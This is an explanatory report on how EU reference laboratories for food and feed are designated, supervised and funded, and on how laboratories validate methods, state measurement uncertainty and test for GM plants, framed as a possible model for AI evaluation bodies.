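# EU reference laboratories for food and feed, and whether their design suits AI evaluation bodies

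## The three tiers of laboratories behind food and feed control

The European Commission designates EU reference laboratories (EURLs) for food and feed to keep test results comparable across the European Union. Each covers one field, such as Salmonella, pesticide residues in cereals or genetically modified food. EURLs provide test methods to national reference laboratories (NRLs), which the Member States appoint for the same field, and check their performance. The NRLs guide their own country's official laboratories, which test the samples that inspectors bring in. The legal basis for all three tiers is Regulation (EU) 2017/625, the Official Controls Regulation, which covers food, feed, animal health and welfare, plant health and pesticides. The arrangement is a possible model for bodies that test AI systems, and how well it would suit them depends on what each tier does for food and under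 what conditions.

### Why laboratories have to agree

An official control is a check by a public authority on whether a business follows the rules within the Regulation's scope. The public body responsible for these checks in a Member State is its competent authority. In Ireland, the central competent authority for food law is the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI). Much of the work needs no laboratory, since an inspector can see a dirty floor or a missing record. But mould toxins in wheat are invisible, so the authority depends on a laboratory to measure them.

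Suppose two countries both allow 5 micrograms of a toxin per kilogram of wheat, and a load contains 5.5. A laboratory in one country loses a fifth of the toxin while extracting it from the grain and reports 4.4. A laboratory in the other loses less and reports 5.4. The same load is then legal in the first country and illegal in the second. Laboratories correct for such losses and state a margin of uncertainty, but their corrections can also differ.

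In the single market, wheat that passes in one Member State can be sold in the others, so a laboratory whose results are too low weakens protection well beyond its own country, while one whose results are too high puts local traders at a disadvantage. The Commission acted on a similar concern in September 2024. EU law already set microbiological criteria for food, but not the methods that official laboratories should use to check them. According to Food Compliance International's *Commission establishes analytical methods for official controls by food business operators* (2024), this gap could harm the quality of controls and distort competition, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2463 laid down methods to close it. Agreement between laboratories also saves work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, hosts several EURLs and credits their work with reducing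 the need to repeat tests.

The same reasoning appears in recital 47 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2017), which links consistent controls to methods that meet scientific standards. The recital also calls for clear rules on which method to choose when several are available, such as one from the standards organisation ISO and another from a national reference laboratory.

### What each tier does

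Official laboratories do the routine testing. Competent authorities designate them under Article 37 to analyse samples from official controls. In Denmark, a designated laboratory must carry out every chemical or microbiological analysis of an official sample, according to the Danish Veterinary and Food Administration. The designation covers only specified tasks, and the laboratory may sell other analyses commercially. In Ireland, two government departments and the food authority share the job of designating laboratories, according to FSAI's *Laboratories*, and the authority has service contracts with the agencies that provide the testing.

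The middle tier exists because an EU laboratory could hardly supervise every official laboratory in 27 countries. Under Article 100, each Member State must designate at least one NRL for each EURL that the Commission has designated through the ordinary procedure. It may choose a laboratory in another Member State, or in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and several countries may share one. A country may also appoint an NRL in a field that has no EURL. Under Article 101, an NRL takes part in the EURL's training and comparison tests, coordinates its country's official laboratories, passes on what it learns and, where appropriate, runs its own comparison tests. *National Reference Centres & Laboratories*, from Austria's health and food safety agency AGES, describes the NRLs as the basis for harmonised testing standards across Europe.

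At the top, an EURL works mainly for the NRLs. Article 94 tasks it with providing them with methods and reference materials (stable materials with a known property, used to check measurements), organising comparison tests, training their staff and giving the Commission technical help. The Dutch public health institute RIVM hosts the EURL for Salmonella. RIVM's *European Union Reference Laboratory for Salmonella* explains that this EURL regularly evaluates the NRLs, and that each NRL evaluates the laboratories that do routine analyses in its country. The EURL's network includes NRLs from all 27 Member States, candidate countries, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom.

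### One sample of wheat

To test wheat for milling in a Danish warehouse for mould toxins, an inspector from the competent authority takes many small portions from different parts of the load and mixes them. This is necessary because the toxins sit in pockets that a single scoop could easily miss. Analysts at an official laboratory grind the mixed sample, extract the toxin with a solvent, measure it and report the amount with its uncertainty. The authority compares that amount with the legal limit and decides whether the wheat may go on sale.

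The Danish NRL does most of its work before the inspector arrives. It has told the official laboratory about suitable methods, trained its staff where necessary, and perhaps sent it material of known content to check its results. Under Article 101, NRLs may also help confirm a finding when a consignment fails.

The EURL for mycotoxins (the toxins that moulds produce) and plant toxins is Wageningen Food Safety Research in the Netherlands. Wageningen Food Safety Research's *European Union Reference Laboratory* describes the EURL's work as giving NRLs analytical methods and coordinating their use, training laboratory staff and supporting Member States. The wheat is not normally sent to Wageningen. The EURL provides a method, some training, and evidence of how the Danish NRL's results compare with those of other countries. Decisions about the load are made by the Danish authority, not the EURL.

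Some samples do go to the EURLs, mostly when the hazard is a pathogen or pest. Article 94 requires EURLs to assist in outbreaks of foodborne disease, animal disease or plant pests by confirming the diagnosis or characterising microbes that national laboratories have isolated.

### From separate laboratories to a general rule

RIVM dates the first reference laboratories of this kind to 1992. Its own, EURL-Salmonella, is among the oldest and traces its origin to Directive 92/117/EEC, a 1992 law on diseases that pass from animals to people. Other laboratories were based on separate acts for their sectors. EU food law grew quickly, above all after the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease", which the European Commission's *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) describes as a turning point. Regulation (EC) No 882/2004 then set common tasks and requirements for what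 were still called "Community reference laboratories". Its Annex VII listed all the food and feed laboratories that earlier acts had designated, according to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 776/2006* (2006). Following the Treaty of Lisbon, the European Commission (2011) replaced "Community" with "European Union" in the name when it updated the list.

The 2017 Regulation replaced the 2004 one and brought plant health into the same law, so that plant pests could have EURLs too. Its Article 92 also gave the Commission a general rule for deciding when a field needs a laboratory.

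Article 92 sets two conditions for requiring an EURL. The first is that the effectiveness of official controls "also depends on" the quality, uniformity and reliability of the methods that official laboratories use and the results they obtain. The second is a recognised need to promote uniform practices in developing or using those methods. Read literally, either condition is enough, though they overlap so much that few fields would meet only one. The word "shall" in both paragraphs makes this a duty, but in practice it is the Commission that recognises the need, and it takes the decision through a delegated act (a legal act that supplements a law under powers from Parliament and Council). The Commission must also regularly review the laboratories' mandates and operation.

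The Commission applied the rule in 2024 when it created an EURL for food improvement agents (additives, flavourings and enzymes). FAO's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1004* (2024), a summary by the UN's food agency, says the EURL was needed to bring some harmony to sampling criteria and to the analytical methods behind data on additives and flavourings, and to support official laboratories that deal with enzymes. In a separate step, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1941* (2024) gave the task to the Belgian institute Sciensano from 1 August 2024, after a public selection.

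### Fields, hosts and numbers

Most EURLs are departments of national or regional institutes that also do other work. The JRC has three of the food and feed laboratories, but it used to have more. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 208/2011* (2011) lists it as host for heavy metals, mycotoxins and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which are contaminants that form in smoke and burning. In 2018, Wageningen Food Safety Research (formerly RIKILT), DTU Food at the Technical University of Denmark and the German state laboratory CVUA Freiburg took over, according to FoodNavigator's *RIKILT, DTU Food and CVUA Freiburg to take over JRC EURL responsibilities* (2018).

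| Field | Host laboratory | Source for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Mycotoxins and plant toxins | Wageningen Food Safety Research, Netherlands | Wageningen Food Safety Research |
| Growth promoters, sedatives and mycotoxins in food of animal origin | Wageningen Food Safety Research, Netherlands | Wageningen Food Safety Research |
| Metals and nitrogenous compounds | DTU Food, Denmark | FoodNavigator |
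| Contaminants that form during processing | DTU Food, Denmark | FoodNavigator |
| Dioxins and other halogenated persistent organic pollutants | CVUA Freiburg, Germany | FoodNavigator |
| Pesticides in cereals and feed | DTU Food, Denmark | FoodNavigator |
| Pesticides that need single residue methods | CVUA Stuttgart, Germany | European Commission, 2011 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | DTU Food, Denmark | FoodNavigator |
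| Salmonella | RIVM, Netherlands | RIVM |
| Food improvement agents | Sciensano, Belgium | European Commission, 2024 |
| Food contact materials | JRC | JRC |
| Feed additives | JRC | JRC |
| Genetically modified food and feed | JRC | JRC |

Other EURLs deal with residues of veterinary medicines, pesticides in other types of food, and other biological hazards. EURLs also cover animal diseases and quarantine plant pests, which fall outside food and feed in the narrow sense. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision* (2024) sets out work in all these fields for 2025 to 2027.

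HaDEA, the executive agency that pays the EU's grants to these laboratories, counts 44 EURLs in *EU Reference Laboratories for Animal and Plant Health, Food and Feed*. That figure includes animal and plant health, so the number for food and feed alone is smaller. HaDEA does not make clear whether the 44 include the JRC's three. The Commission's funding plan has entries for their fields, which suggests that they are included; if not, the total is 47.

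The "196 national reference laboratories" in the European Commission's 2025 simplification document appear to cover only plant health, feed additives and food contact materials. The passage is about those three fields, and the number matches the sum of two figures given later: 142 technical units in the plant health NRLs, and 54 NRLs for the other two fields. With some 44 EURLs and 27 Member States, the duty in Article 100 implies more than a thousand designations. The number of separate institutes must be far lower, since one institute can hold many designations.

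### Bodies that resemble the EURLs

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risk and advises on how much of a substance people can eat without harm, whereas the laboratories measure how much of it is in the food. The two are connected in several ways. For example, EURLs for pesticides help EFSA review maximum residue levels, and Member States send EFSA their monitoring data on antimicrobial resistance, as the European Commission describes in its plan for 2025 to 2027.

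Accreditation bodies, such as COFRAC in France and BELAC in Belgium, confirm that a laboratory is competent to use stated methods. They assess laboratories against EN ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. EURLs develop the methods and coordinate their use across countries. They must also be accredited, by an accreditation body in their host country.

Articles 95 to 98 of the Regulation provide for EU reference centres, which are easy to confuse with reference laboratories. Centres for animal welfare develop welfare indicators, carry out studies and train inspectors. Much of the evidence on welfare comes from watching animals, which may explain why the law provides for a centre of expertise instead of a laboratory. The Commission may also designate centres for the authenticity and integrity of the food chain, which help combat fraud. Where necessary,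 these can take on some of an EURL's tasks, as long as they don't duplicate its work.

Other laws have created EU reference laboratories with almost the same title. Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, on serious cross-border threats to health, provides for a network of them to support public health laboratories. Food Safety Magazine's *Three EU Reference Labs for Foodborne Diseases Become Operational* (2026) reports that the Commission has designated ten EU reference laboratories for this network, the last of which starts work in January 2027. One covers food- and water-borne bacteria, according to *Three more EU reference laboratories for public health designated*, an announcement by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which coordinates the network. Salmonella therefore falls within two systems. RIVM's EURL works with laboratories that test samples from the food chain,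 and the newer laboratory supports the surveillance of disease in people. Christoph Buchta, of an Austrian association for quality assurance in medical testing, describes a further set under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. The JRC also hosts an EURL for alternatives to animal testing, which has nothing to do with official controls on food. The surest way to tell these laboratories apart is to look up the law that created each one.

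## How reference laboratories are designated, supervised and funded

The Commission has to take two decisions before an EURL can start work. It first decides that a field needs a laboratory, through a delegated act under Article 92. It then chooses an institute to fill the role, through an implementing act under Article 93. Parliament and the Council can veto the delegated act but not the implementing act, which only applies the law to a particular case.

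The Commission decides whether a field needs an EURL separately from which laboratory should host it. If an institute closes its laboratory or lets its standards slip, the Commission can therefore look for a new host without reopening the question of need.

### How the Commission chose Sciensano

The EURL for food improvement agents went through both steps in 2024. The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1004 on 22 January and published it on 3 April. Most of that gap was probably the time Parliament and the Council have to object. The EURL then existed in law but had no host, staff or budget.

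The Commission then held a public selection and judged the applications against the general requirements in Article 93(3), the tasks in Article 94 and the criteria in its call, according to Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1941. The decision is dated 22 July and took effect on 1 August, to give Sciensano time to prepare a work programme for the next budget period. The process took a little over six months from the adoption of the delegated act.

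The decision gives the outcome of the selection but not the scores or the number of applicants, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Sciensano beat strong rivals or was the only candidate.

Under Article 93, the Commission can either set a fixed term of at least five years for a designation or leave the end date open and review the designation regularly. It chose regular review for Sciensano. Neither the article nor the decision sets an interval for these reviews. An open-ended designation suits work that takes years to build up, such as developing and validating methods, but it also means the host has no set date on which it must compete for the role again.

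Two of the JRC's laboratories, for genetically modified food and for feed additives, skip the selection because other EU laws name them directly.

### What a host must have

Article 93(3) lists the requirements the Commission must apply when choosing a host laboratory. The laboratory must be accredited, although plant health laboratories are sometimes exempt. It must also be impartial, have suitable staff and equipment, and be ready for emergencies.

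An EURL must be free from any conflict of interest, including situations that could affect its impartiality only indirectly. An institute that earned much of its income from testing for food companies might have trouble meeting this requirement. However, Article 93 does not prevent an institute from being both an EURL and the NRL of its own country. In that case, the institute organises comparison tests in which its own staff take part. EURL staff have the same duty of confidentiality as the authorities that carry out official controls.

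The rules on resources are more flexible. A host must "have, or have contractual access to" qualified staff, and must own or have access to the necessary premises and equipment. It can therefore hire specialists from a university or use another institute's high-security laboratory. This lets more institutes qualify as hosts, because few own everything an EURL might need.

A separate requirement covers equipment for emergencies. A host may also borrow this equipment, but the arrangement could fail during an outbreak, when the owner needs it too. Biosecurity standards apply only where relevant, and they matter much more for a laboratory that keeps live foot-and-mouth virus than for one that measures pesticide residues.

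Staff must also know international standards and keep up with research. These conditions describe what a good laboratory has and include little about what it achieves, such as whether the national laboratories in its network produce more reliable results after a few years.

### How the Commission supervises the laboratories

Under Article 99, the Commission can check whether an EURL meets the requirements in Article 93(3) and performs its tasks under Article 94. If it finds a failure, it must hear the laboratory's comments and then either withdraw the designation or "take any other appropriate measure", which can be as mild as a request for improvements. The article sets no schedule for the checks and no deadline for correcting failures.

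The Commission does not seem to have withdrawn a designation for non-compliance so far. The hosts may simply be good, as expected when they are selected from established institutes, or the Commission may settle problems quietly, as Article 99 allows. Either way, withdrawal would disrupt the work of the NRLs in that field, which would lose their source of methods and comparison tests until a new host was ready.

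The work programmes give the Commission more practical control. An EURL is responsible only for the Article 94 tasks included in its annual or multiannual programme, which must follow the Commission's priorities. The Commission also approves the programmes that EU grants fund. If it wants more training or another comparison test, it can ask for this in the next programme without reconsidering the laboratory's designation.

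Article 99 also lets the Commission add requirements or tasks by delegated act, but only in response to new or emerging risks, new animal diseases or plant pests, or new legal requirements.

### How Member States appoint national laboratories

Governments have more freedom in choosing NRLs than the Commission has in choosing EURLs. Article 100 does not require a public selection, a minimum term or the EURL's approval. A country may appoint several NRLs for the same field, provided they work closely together. The government tells the Commission, the EURL and the other Member States which laboratory it has chosen, and publishes the laboratory's name and address. The EURL publishes a list of all the NRLs in its field.

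The duty to appoint an NRL for each EURL is most burdensome for small countries. Luxembourg has well under a million inhabitants but must make about 40 designations to cover the same fields as Germany. Building a specialised laboratory for each would make little sense when some would receive only a few samples a year.

Luxembourg can instead appoint a laboratory in Belgium, which may already be the Belgian NRL for the same field. That laboratory would then carry out an NRL's tasks for both countries. This arrangement is weakest when an outbreak affects both countries at once. Article 101 requires an NRL to assist the country that designated it, but has no rule on which country comes first when one laboratory serves two.

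National authorities also supervise NRLs. Article 100 applies the audit rules for official laboratories to them. A competent authority must audit the laboratories it has designated, unless their accreditation makes an audit redundant. If an audit reveals a serious failing, such as poor results in comparison tests, and the laboratory does not correct it in time, the authority must immediately withdraw the designation, completely or for certain tasks. An NRL that performs badly therefore faces a stricter rule than an EURL, for which the Commission can always choose a milder measure. However, a government may hesitate to drop the only laboratory in the country that can do the work.

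### British laboratories after Brexit

After Brexit, the Commission used the two-step design on a larger scale. British institutes had hosted several EURLs, mostly for animal diseases. The fields still needed laboratories, so the Commission had to find new hosts. The EURL for foot-and-mouth disease moved from the Pirbright Institute to the French agency ANSES and Sciensano, which share the role. The EURL for avian influenza moved from the British government's laboratory at Weybridge to an Italian institute near Padua. For food, a laboratory at Weymouth had covered bacteria and viruses in shellfish, and Sweden's food agency became the EURL for foodborne viruses.

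Brexit also narrowed the choice of NRLs, since Member States can no longer appoint a laboratory in Great Britain. However, the EURL for Salmonella still includes the United Kingdom in its network, perhaps partly because many EU food rules still apply in Northern Ireland.

A new agreement could bring the two systems closer together. On 20 November 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom announced a common sanitary and phytosanitary area, in which both would follow the same rules on food, animals and plants. The text is still a draft and needs legal checks, translation and signature, according to Fella's House of Commons Library briefing, *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (2026). It can enter into force only once both sides have ratified it and two other agreements, on emissions trading and a youth scheme.

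The preamble to the European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* provides for official controls in the United Kingdom to follow the same rules as in the EU. The United Kingdom would also have to adopt later changes to those rules. The UK government's guidance *SPS Agreement* lists the Official Controls Regulation among the EU laws in scope from 1 March 2028. The rules on reference laboratories are part of that Regulation, so they appear to be in scope too.

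The guidance does not explain how these rules would work for a country outside the EU. It leaves open whether the United Kingdom would have to appoint an NRL for every EURL, and whether British institutes could compete to host EURLs again. Hosting is unlikely unless the agreement adapts Article 93, because that article refers to the Member State "where the European Union reference laboratory is located".

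According to the preamble, the United Kingdom would help fund only the EU activities in which it takes part. British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026), a summary by the farming unions' Brussels office, mentions access to EFSA, the Community Plant Variety Office and parts of the European Chemicals Agency. It doesn't mention reference laboratories, but it only gives examples and may be incomplete. British official laboratories should expect some changes either way. Howell-Jones's *Programme Update* (2026), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, lists them among the partners whose responsibilities an agreement would change.

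### What the EU pays

The EU covers 100% of an EURL's eligible costs. Member States pay for the everyday work of their NRLs, which gives small countries another reason to share them.

The Single Market Programme, which runs from 2021 to 2027, currently funds the EURLs. HaDEA awards the grants directly, without an open call for proposals. Most of the laboratories have already been through a public selection, and each is the only one with its mandate. A laboratory must still show that its planned work adds value at EU level, and the grant depends on the programme having enough money.

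The most detailed public figures are in the European Commission's *Final Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 652/2014 (Union common financial framework)* (2026), which covers spending on food safety, animal health and plant health under the previous programme, from 2014 to 2020. Its figures for EURLs stop in 2019.

| Year | Laboratories | Total payments (€ million) | Average per laboratory (€ thousand) |
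|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 44 | 14.01 | 318 |
| 2015 | 43 | 14.49 | 337 |
| 2016 | 45 | 14.58 | 324 |
| 2017 | 45 | 14.58 | 324 |
| 2018 | 47 | 15.35 | 327 |
| 2019 | 47 | 20.73 | 441 |

About 80% of the increase came in 2019, although the European Commission describes it as gradual. Between 2014 and 2018 the total grew by just under 10%, and the average per laboratory by less than 3%. In 2019 both rose by 35%, while the number of laboratories stayed the same. The Commission links the 2019 increase to a wider range of work and to outbreaks of animal diseases such as African swine fever. The outbreaks may explain higher grants for a few animal health laboratories, but the table does not show which laboratories received the extra money.

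The totals for 2016 and 2017 are also identical, at €14,578,610. Actual spending by 45 laboratories is very unlikely to be exactly the same two years in a row, so some of these "payments" may be budgeted amounts.

Funding for EU reference laboratories (EURLs) is modest. The average EURL received less than half a million euros in 2019 to support laboratories across the EU. The EU's training programme for food and animal health inspectors had a budget of €18 million that year, nearly as much as all the EURLs together received.

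HaDEA now funds 44 EURLs and four reference centres. At the average 2019 grant, the 44 laboratories would cost about €19.4 million a year. This estimate is rough because prices have risen and the laboratories' tasks have changed since 2019.

Funding after 2027 depends on the EU's next long-term budget. In its evaluation, the Commission argues for keeping a central fund for the EURLs, training and vaccine banks, which it calls "indispensable" for applying the rules uniformly. It also recommends simplifying procedures where possible.

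### How strong the evidence of success is

The European Commission concludes in the same evaluation that the EURLs have been effective. Its main argument is that the EU funded more laboratories and paid them more, which "suggests that EURLs have been able to scale their operations effectively". This doesn't follow, because a laboratory that receives 35% more money may do more or better work, or the same work at a higher cost.

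The Commission presents rising payments for EURLs as a sign of success, while elsewhere in the evaluation it presents falling payments for animal diseases as a sign that eradication programmes have worked. Either reading could be correct, but spending figures alone are not enough to confirm it. For animal diseases, the Commission could at least compare payments with the number of outbreaks, but it offers no comparable measure for the laboratories.

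Its conclusion on efficiency has a similar problem. The Commission writes that the laboratories maintained their services "without significant disparities in resource distribution", but the published averages are the total divided by the number of laboratories. They would be the same whether every laboratory received an equal share or a few received most of the money.

Besides examining spending, the Commission sent a questionnaire to the competent authorities of the Member States. Their answers can show whether authorities value the EURLs, but not whether laboratories in different countries now obtain more similar results. In the evaluation's overview of methods, the only example of an indicator for EURLs is the "allocation of funds".

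The evaluation is also unclear about what would have happened without the funding. One annex says the Commission considered this question as part of its method, but another says there was no reliable basis for the comparison and that the benefits could not be expressed in money. The Commission lists less duplication and fewer inconclusive test results among the benefits of EURLs and training, but gives no figures for either.

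The evaluation builds on a mid-term study by contractors including Wageningen University & Research, whose food safety institute now hosts two EURLs. This connection is a reason to want evidence from other sources as well.

Better evidence should already exist, because Article 94 requires EURLs to report the results of their comparison tests to the Commission and the Member States. If the network works, more NRLs should obtain acceptable results over the years, and the differences between countries should shrink. The evaluation's list of evidence does not include these results. The EURL for food improvement agents would be a good place to start, because its field had no EURL before 2024. Later rounds of its comparison tests could be compared with the first to see whether the NRLs' results have moved closer together.

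## Reference methods and reference materials

EURLs supply national laboratories with methods of analysis and materials for checking those methods. A method is a written procedure that covers every step from preparing the sample to calculating the result. Two laboratories that extract a toxin with different solvents are using different methods, even if they have the same type of instrument.

A validated method has been shown in experiments to work well enough for a stated purpose, including the type of food to be tested. A toxin test that works in wheat may fail in coffee because other substances interfere with the measurement, so the test needs separate validation for coffee. A reference method is the one laboratories use to judge other methods for the same task. For Salmonella in food, the reference method is a culture that takes several days, and a company that sells a faster test has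 to show that the test detects the bacteria about as reliably.

### Which method a laboratory must use

In Article 34 of the Official Controls Regulation, the European Union ranks the methods that official laboratories may use:

1. a method that EU rules prescribe, or one that meets the performance criteria in EU rules;
2. a method that follows internationally recognised rules or protocols, such as those accepted by the European standards body CEN, or a validated method that the EURL has developed or recommends;
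3. a method that follows national rules (or, if there are none, a validated method from the NRL), or another method that one or more laboratories have validated under an accepted scientific protocol.

A laboratory moves down the list in Article 34 only when the level above has nothing suitable. Within a level, it chooses the method that fits its needs. An international standard normally takes precedence over an NRL's own method, but a European standard and an EURL's method rank equally. Official laboratories in two countries can therefore use different methods while both complying with Article 34. The EURL then has to rely on advice and comparison tests to make their results comparable.

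Article 34 also covers emergencies. For example, if a new contaminant is found in baby food and no listed method exists, the NRL, or another designated laboratory if the field has no NRL, may use any method that works until someone has validated a suitable one.

Annex III of the Regulation lists the measures that should describe a method, such as its precision and its limit of detection. It gives preference to methods that work for whole groups of products over those that work for only one. The precision figures should come from a trial in several laboratories, and the trial's results must be published or freely available. When only one laboratory can validate a method, it should follow an international protocol or test the method against established criteria. ISO's *Molecular biomarker analysis* (2025), one such protocol, sets minimum requirements for a single laboratory that validates a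 DNA test with a yes-or-no result.

### Prescribed methods and performance criteria

EU rules can prescribe one method or set criteria that any method may meet. The 2024 rules on microbiological testing prescribe methods. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808, which covers residues of veterinary medicines, instead sets requirements for a method's performance. A laboratory may choose its own instrument and procedure if it can prove that they meet these requirements.

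Whether the rules should name a method or set performance criteria depends partly on what the laboratory is measuring. The fat content of a biscuit is, in practice, whatever a certain solvent removes under certain conditions. A different solvent removes a different amount, and there is no true value apart from the method, so the rules have to name a method. A mould toxin is a molecule with a known structure, and the amount in a load of wheat is the same whichever method an analyst uses, so the rules can accept any method that comes close enough to that amount.

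Criteria let laboratories adopt better equipment without waiting for a change in the law. But two methods can meet the same criteria and still give results on opposite sides of a legal limit. Suppose the limit for a toxin is 5 micrograms per kilogram, a sample contains exactly that amount, and the rules allow an average error of 10%. A method that gives 4.6 on average and one that gives 5.4 would both meet the criterion.

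### How analysts measure performance

The terms that describe a method's performance are easiest to compare using a single material. The figures below are invented and assume wheat flour containing exactly 5.0 micrograms of a toxin per kilogram.

| Term | Meaning | Example (micrograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Trueness | How close the average of many results is to the true value | The average is 4.8, which is 4% too low |
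| Repeatability | How much results vary when one analyst repeats the test in the same laboratory within a short time | The standard deviation is 0.24, or 5% of the average |
| Reproducibility | How much results vary when different laboratories use the same method | The standard deviation is 0.48, or 10% of the average |
| Limit of detection | The smallest amount that the laboratory can tell apart from none | 0.2 |
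| Limit of quantification | The smallest amount that it can measure with acceptable precision | 0.6 |
| Measurement uncertainty | The range around a result that very probably contains the true value | 4.8 ± 1.0 |

Good repeatability does not guarantee a correct result. A laboratory that loses a fifth of the toxin in every test will get nearly the same answer each time, but it will always be too low. Reproducibility is usually worse than repeatability because laboratories differ in their staff, equipment and habits. The limits of detection and quantification matter when only traces are present. If this laboratory finds about 0.4 micrograms, it can report that the toxin is present but can't give a reliable amount.

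### When a result above the limit is a breach

A result slightly above a legal limit does not prove that the food is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 micrograms and the measurement uncertainty is 20%. A result of 5.5 means 5.5 ± 1.1, so the true amount could be as low as 4.4, and the authority accepts the load. A result of 6.5 means 6.5 ± 1.3. Even the lower end, 5.2, is above the limit, so the authority rejects the load. This approach gives the trader the benefit of the doubt, but it also lets through some loads that are over the limit.

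Regulation (EU) No 619/2011 applies the same reasoning to animal feed that contains traces of genetically modified (GM) plants whose EU authorisation is pending or has expired. It limits these traces to 0.1% by mass. The Commission chose this limit because it is the lowest level at which official laboratories obtain satisfactorily similar results, not because feed becomes unsafe above it.

*Technical Guidance Document from the European Union Reference Laboratory* (Mazzara, Plan and colleagues, 2011) explains how a laboratory should apply the limit. The laboratory reports its result as x ± U, where x is the measured value and U is the expanded uncertainty, and the feed is in breach only if x − U is at least 0.1%. U is twice the laboratory's relative standard deviation under repeatability conditions. The highest deviation allowed is 25%, so U can be up to 50% of 0.1%, or 0.05%. With that maximum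 uncertainty, a laboratory finds a breach only if it measures at least 0.15%.

Mazzara and colleagues warn laboratories not to treat 0.15% as a fixed threshold, because each must calculate its own uncertainty. A more precise laboratory with a deviation of 10% has a U of 0.02% and reports a breach from 0.12%. If this laboratory and one with a threshold of 0.15% both measure 0.13% in the same feed, only the more precise one reports a breach. The 25% cap on the deviation limits such differences between laboratories but doesn't eliminate them.

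The worked example calculates the 50% uncertainty from the limit rather than from the laboratory's result. If a laboratory took 50% of a result of 0.15%, it would report 0.15% ± 0.075% and find no breach. Its threshold for finding a breach would rise to 0.20%. Laboratories therefore have to agree on how to calculate uncertainty as well as on how to measure.

Laboratories have not always reported their measurement uncertainty properly. In a 2013 exercise for GMO laboratories, only 58% of participants gave complete and consistent information on it, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Comparative testing report*. The figure is old, but it came two years after the Regulation had made uncertainty decisive for feed.

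### How the EU validates a DNA test for a GM plant

A company that wants to sell a GM plant as food or feed in the EU must supply a test that detects it. The EU reference laboratory for GM food and feed (EURL GMFF), which the JRC hosts, validates the test before the EU decides on authorisation.

The usual test uses real-time PCR, which repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA while an instrument measures the growing signal. For a GM plant, the best target is the junction between the inserted DNA and the plant's own, because it is unique to one insertion, which specialists call an event. The analyst also measures a gene that all plants of the species have and compares the two to find the GM share.

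Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so a sample that starts with less target DNA needs more cycles for its signal to reach a set level. A sample with 0.1% GM maize has a thousandth of the target DNA in pure GM maize and needs about ten more cycles, since doubling ten times multiplies by 1,024. Even an error of a third of a cycle changes the result by about a quarter.

The EURL GMFF (2024) describes the validation in five steps.

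The company's application includes the method, data on its performance, control samples, and samples of the food or feed. It also includes the DNA sequence of the insert and its surroundings, and proof that the company has paid a fixed contribution to the costs.

The EURL checks the data on paper against criteria from the European Network of GMO Laboratories (ENGL), which brings together the laboratories that enforce GMO rules. Average results must lie within 25% of the true value. The relative standard deviation must not exceed 25% for repeatability across the method's working range, and 35% for reproducibility, or 50% when the GM share is below 0.2%.

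The EURL's staff check the control samples and try out the method in their own laboratory. They also test the procedure for extracting DNA from the food, unless an earlier validation has covered it. For the feed limit, they measure material with 0.1% GM content 15 times and publish the resulting deviation, according to Mazzara and colleagues.

Twelve NRLs test the method in a joint trial. The EURL invites laboratories to take part and selects randomly from the volunteers, so it can't pick only the best ones. The Joint Research Centre's (JRC) *Event-specific method for the quantification of maize line T25 using real-time PCR* describes an earlier trial for the GM maize T25. Bayer CropScience supplied DNA from pure T25 maize and from maize without T25. The JRC used this DNA to prepare calibration samples, as well as blind samples whose GM content the participants did not know.

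The EURL analyses the results and reports them to EFSA. It publishes the validation report and the full protocol on its website, so any laboratory can use the method.

The process has to fit within EFSA's legal limit of six months for its opinion, though this limit can be extended if the company has to supply more information. Applications for a cross between two GM plants may need less work, because the methods for the parents may already have been through a full trial. The EURL then checks in its own laboratory that those methods also work on the new plant.

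The company supplies the test because it knows exactly which DNA it inserted. Without that information, a laboratory would have to search for the junction itself. The arrangement may look like a conflict of interest, since authorities will use the test to check the company's own product. The in-house tests and the trial protect against a method that works only when the company runs it.

The acceptance limits also show a weakness in how laboratories calculate uncertainty for feed. At 0.1%, the ENGL accepts a deviation of 50% between laboratories, but under the guidance from Mazzara and colleagues, a laboratory calculates uncertainty from its own repeatability, which can be at most 25%. If a laboratory's results are always too high or too low, its repeatability will not show this error, and its stated uncertainty could be too small.

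Each official laboratory must verify that a validated method works when its own staff use it. For the feed limit, the laboratory needs at least ten results on material with about 0.1% GM content. Mazzara and colleagues suggest five separate DNA extractions with two measurements on each, which captures some of the variation from extraction. If the deviation exceeds 25%, the laboratory may not use the method for routine tests.

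### What makes a reference material usable

Almost every step of a validation needs material with a known content. Without it, analysts can measure how much their results vary but cannot tell whether they are right. For the most demanding uses, laboratories buy certified reference materials. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2025) defines these in its guidelines on GMO analysis as reference materials with a certificate for one or more values that the producer has established by a technically valid procedure.

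A reference material has to be uniform. If one bottle of maize flour contains more GM maize than the next, two laboratories can get different results without either making a mistake. So producers grind and mix the flour thoroughly and test bottles from across the batch. The material must also be stable. Producers store bottles at different temperatures, measure them over months or years, and use the results to set storage conditions and an expiry date.

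The stated value must be traceable, which means an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to an accepted standard. For GM flour, the chain can be short. If a producer mixes 1 gram of pure GM flour into 999 grams of ordinary flour, the mixture's GM content is 0.1% by mass, and a calibrated balance links that value to the kilogram.

DNA tests count copies of DNA, while the feed limit refers to mass. Most traded maize is hybrid and carries the insert from only one of its parents. Mazzara and colleagues therefore propose treating the GM share in DNA copies as half the share by mass. The actual ratio varies from about 40% when the GM parent is male to 60% when it is female. Soya normally inherits the insert from both parents, so its two shares are equal.

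A feed with 0.18% hybrid GM maize by mass would give about 0.09% in DNA copies. A laboratory that compared the 0.09% directly with the limit of 0.1% would miss a possible breach. The unit of the result depends on the calibration material, so an analyst who ignores the unit on the certificate can misread the result even when the certified value is correct.

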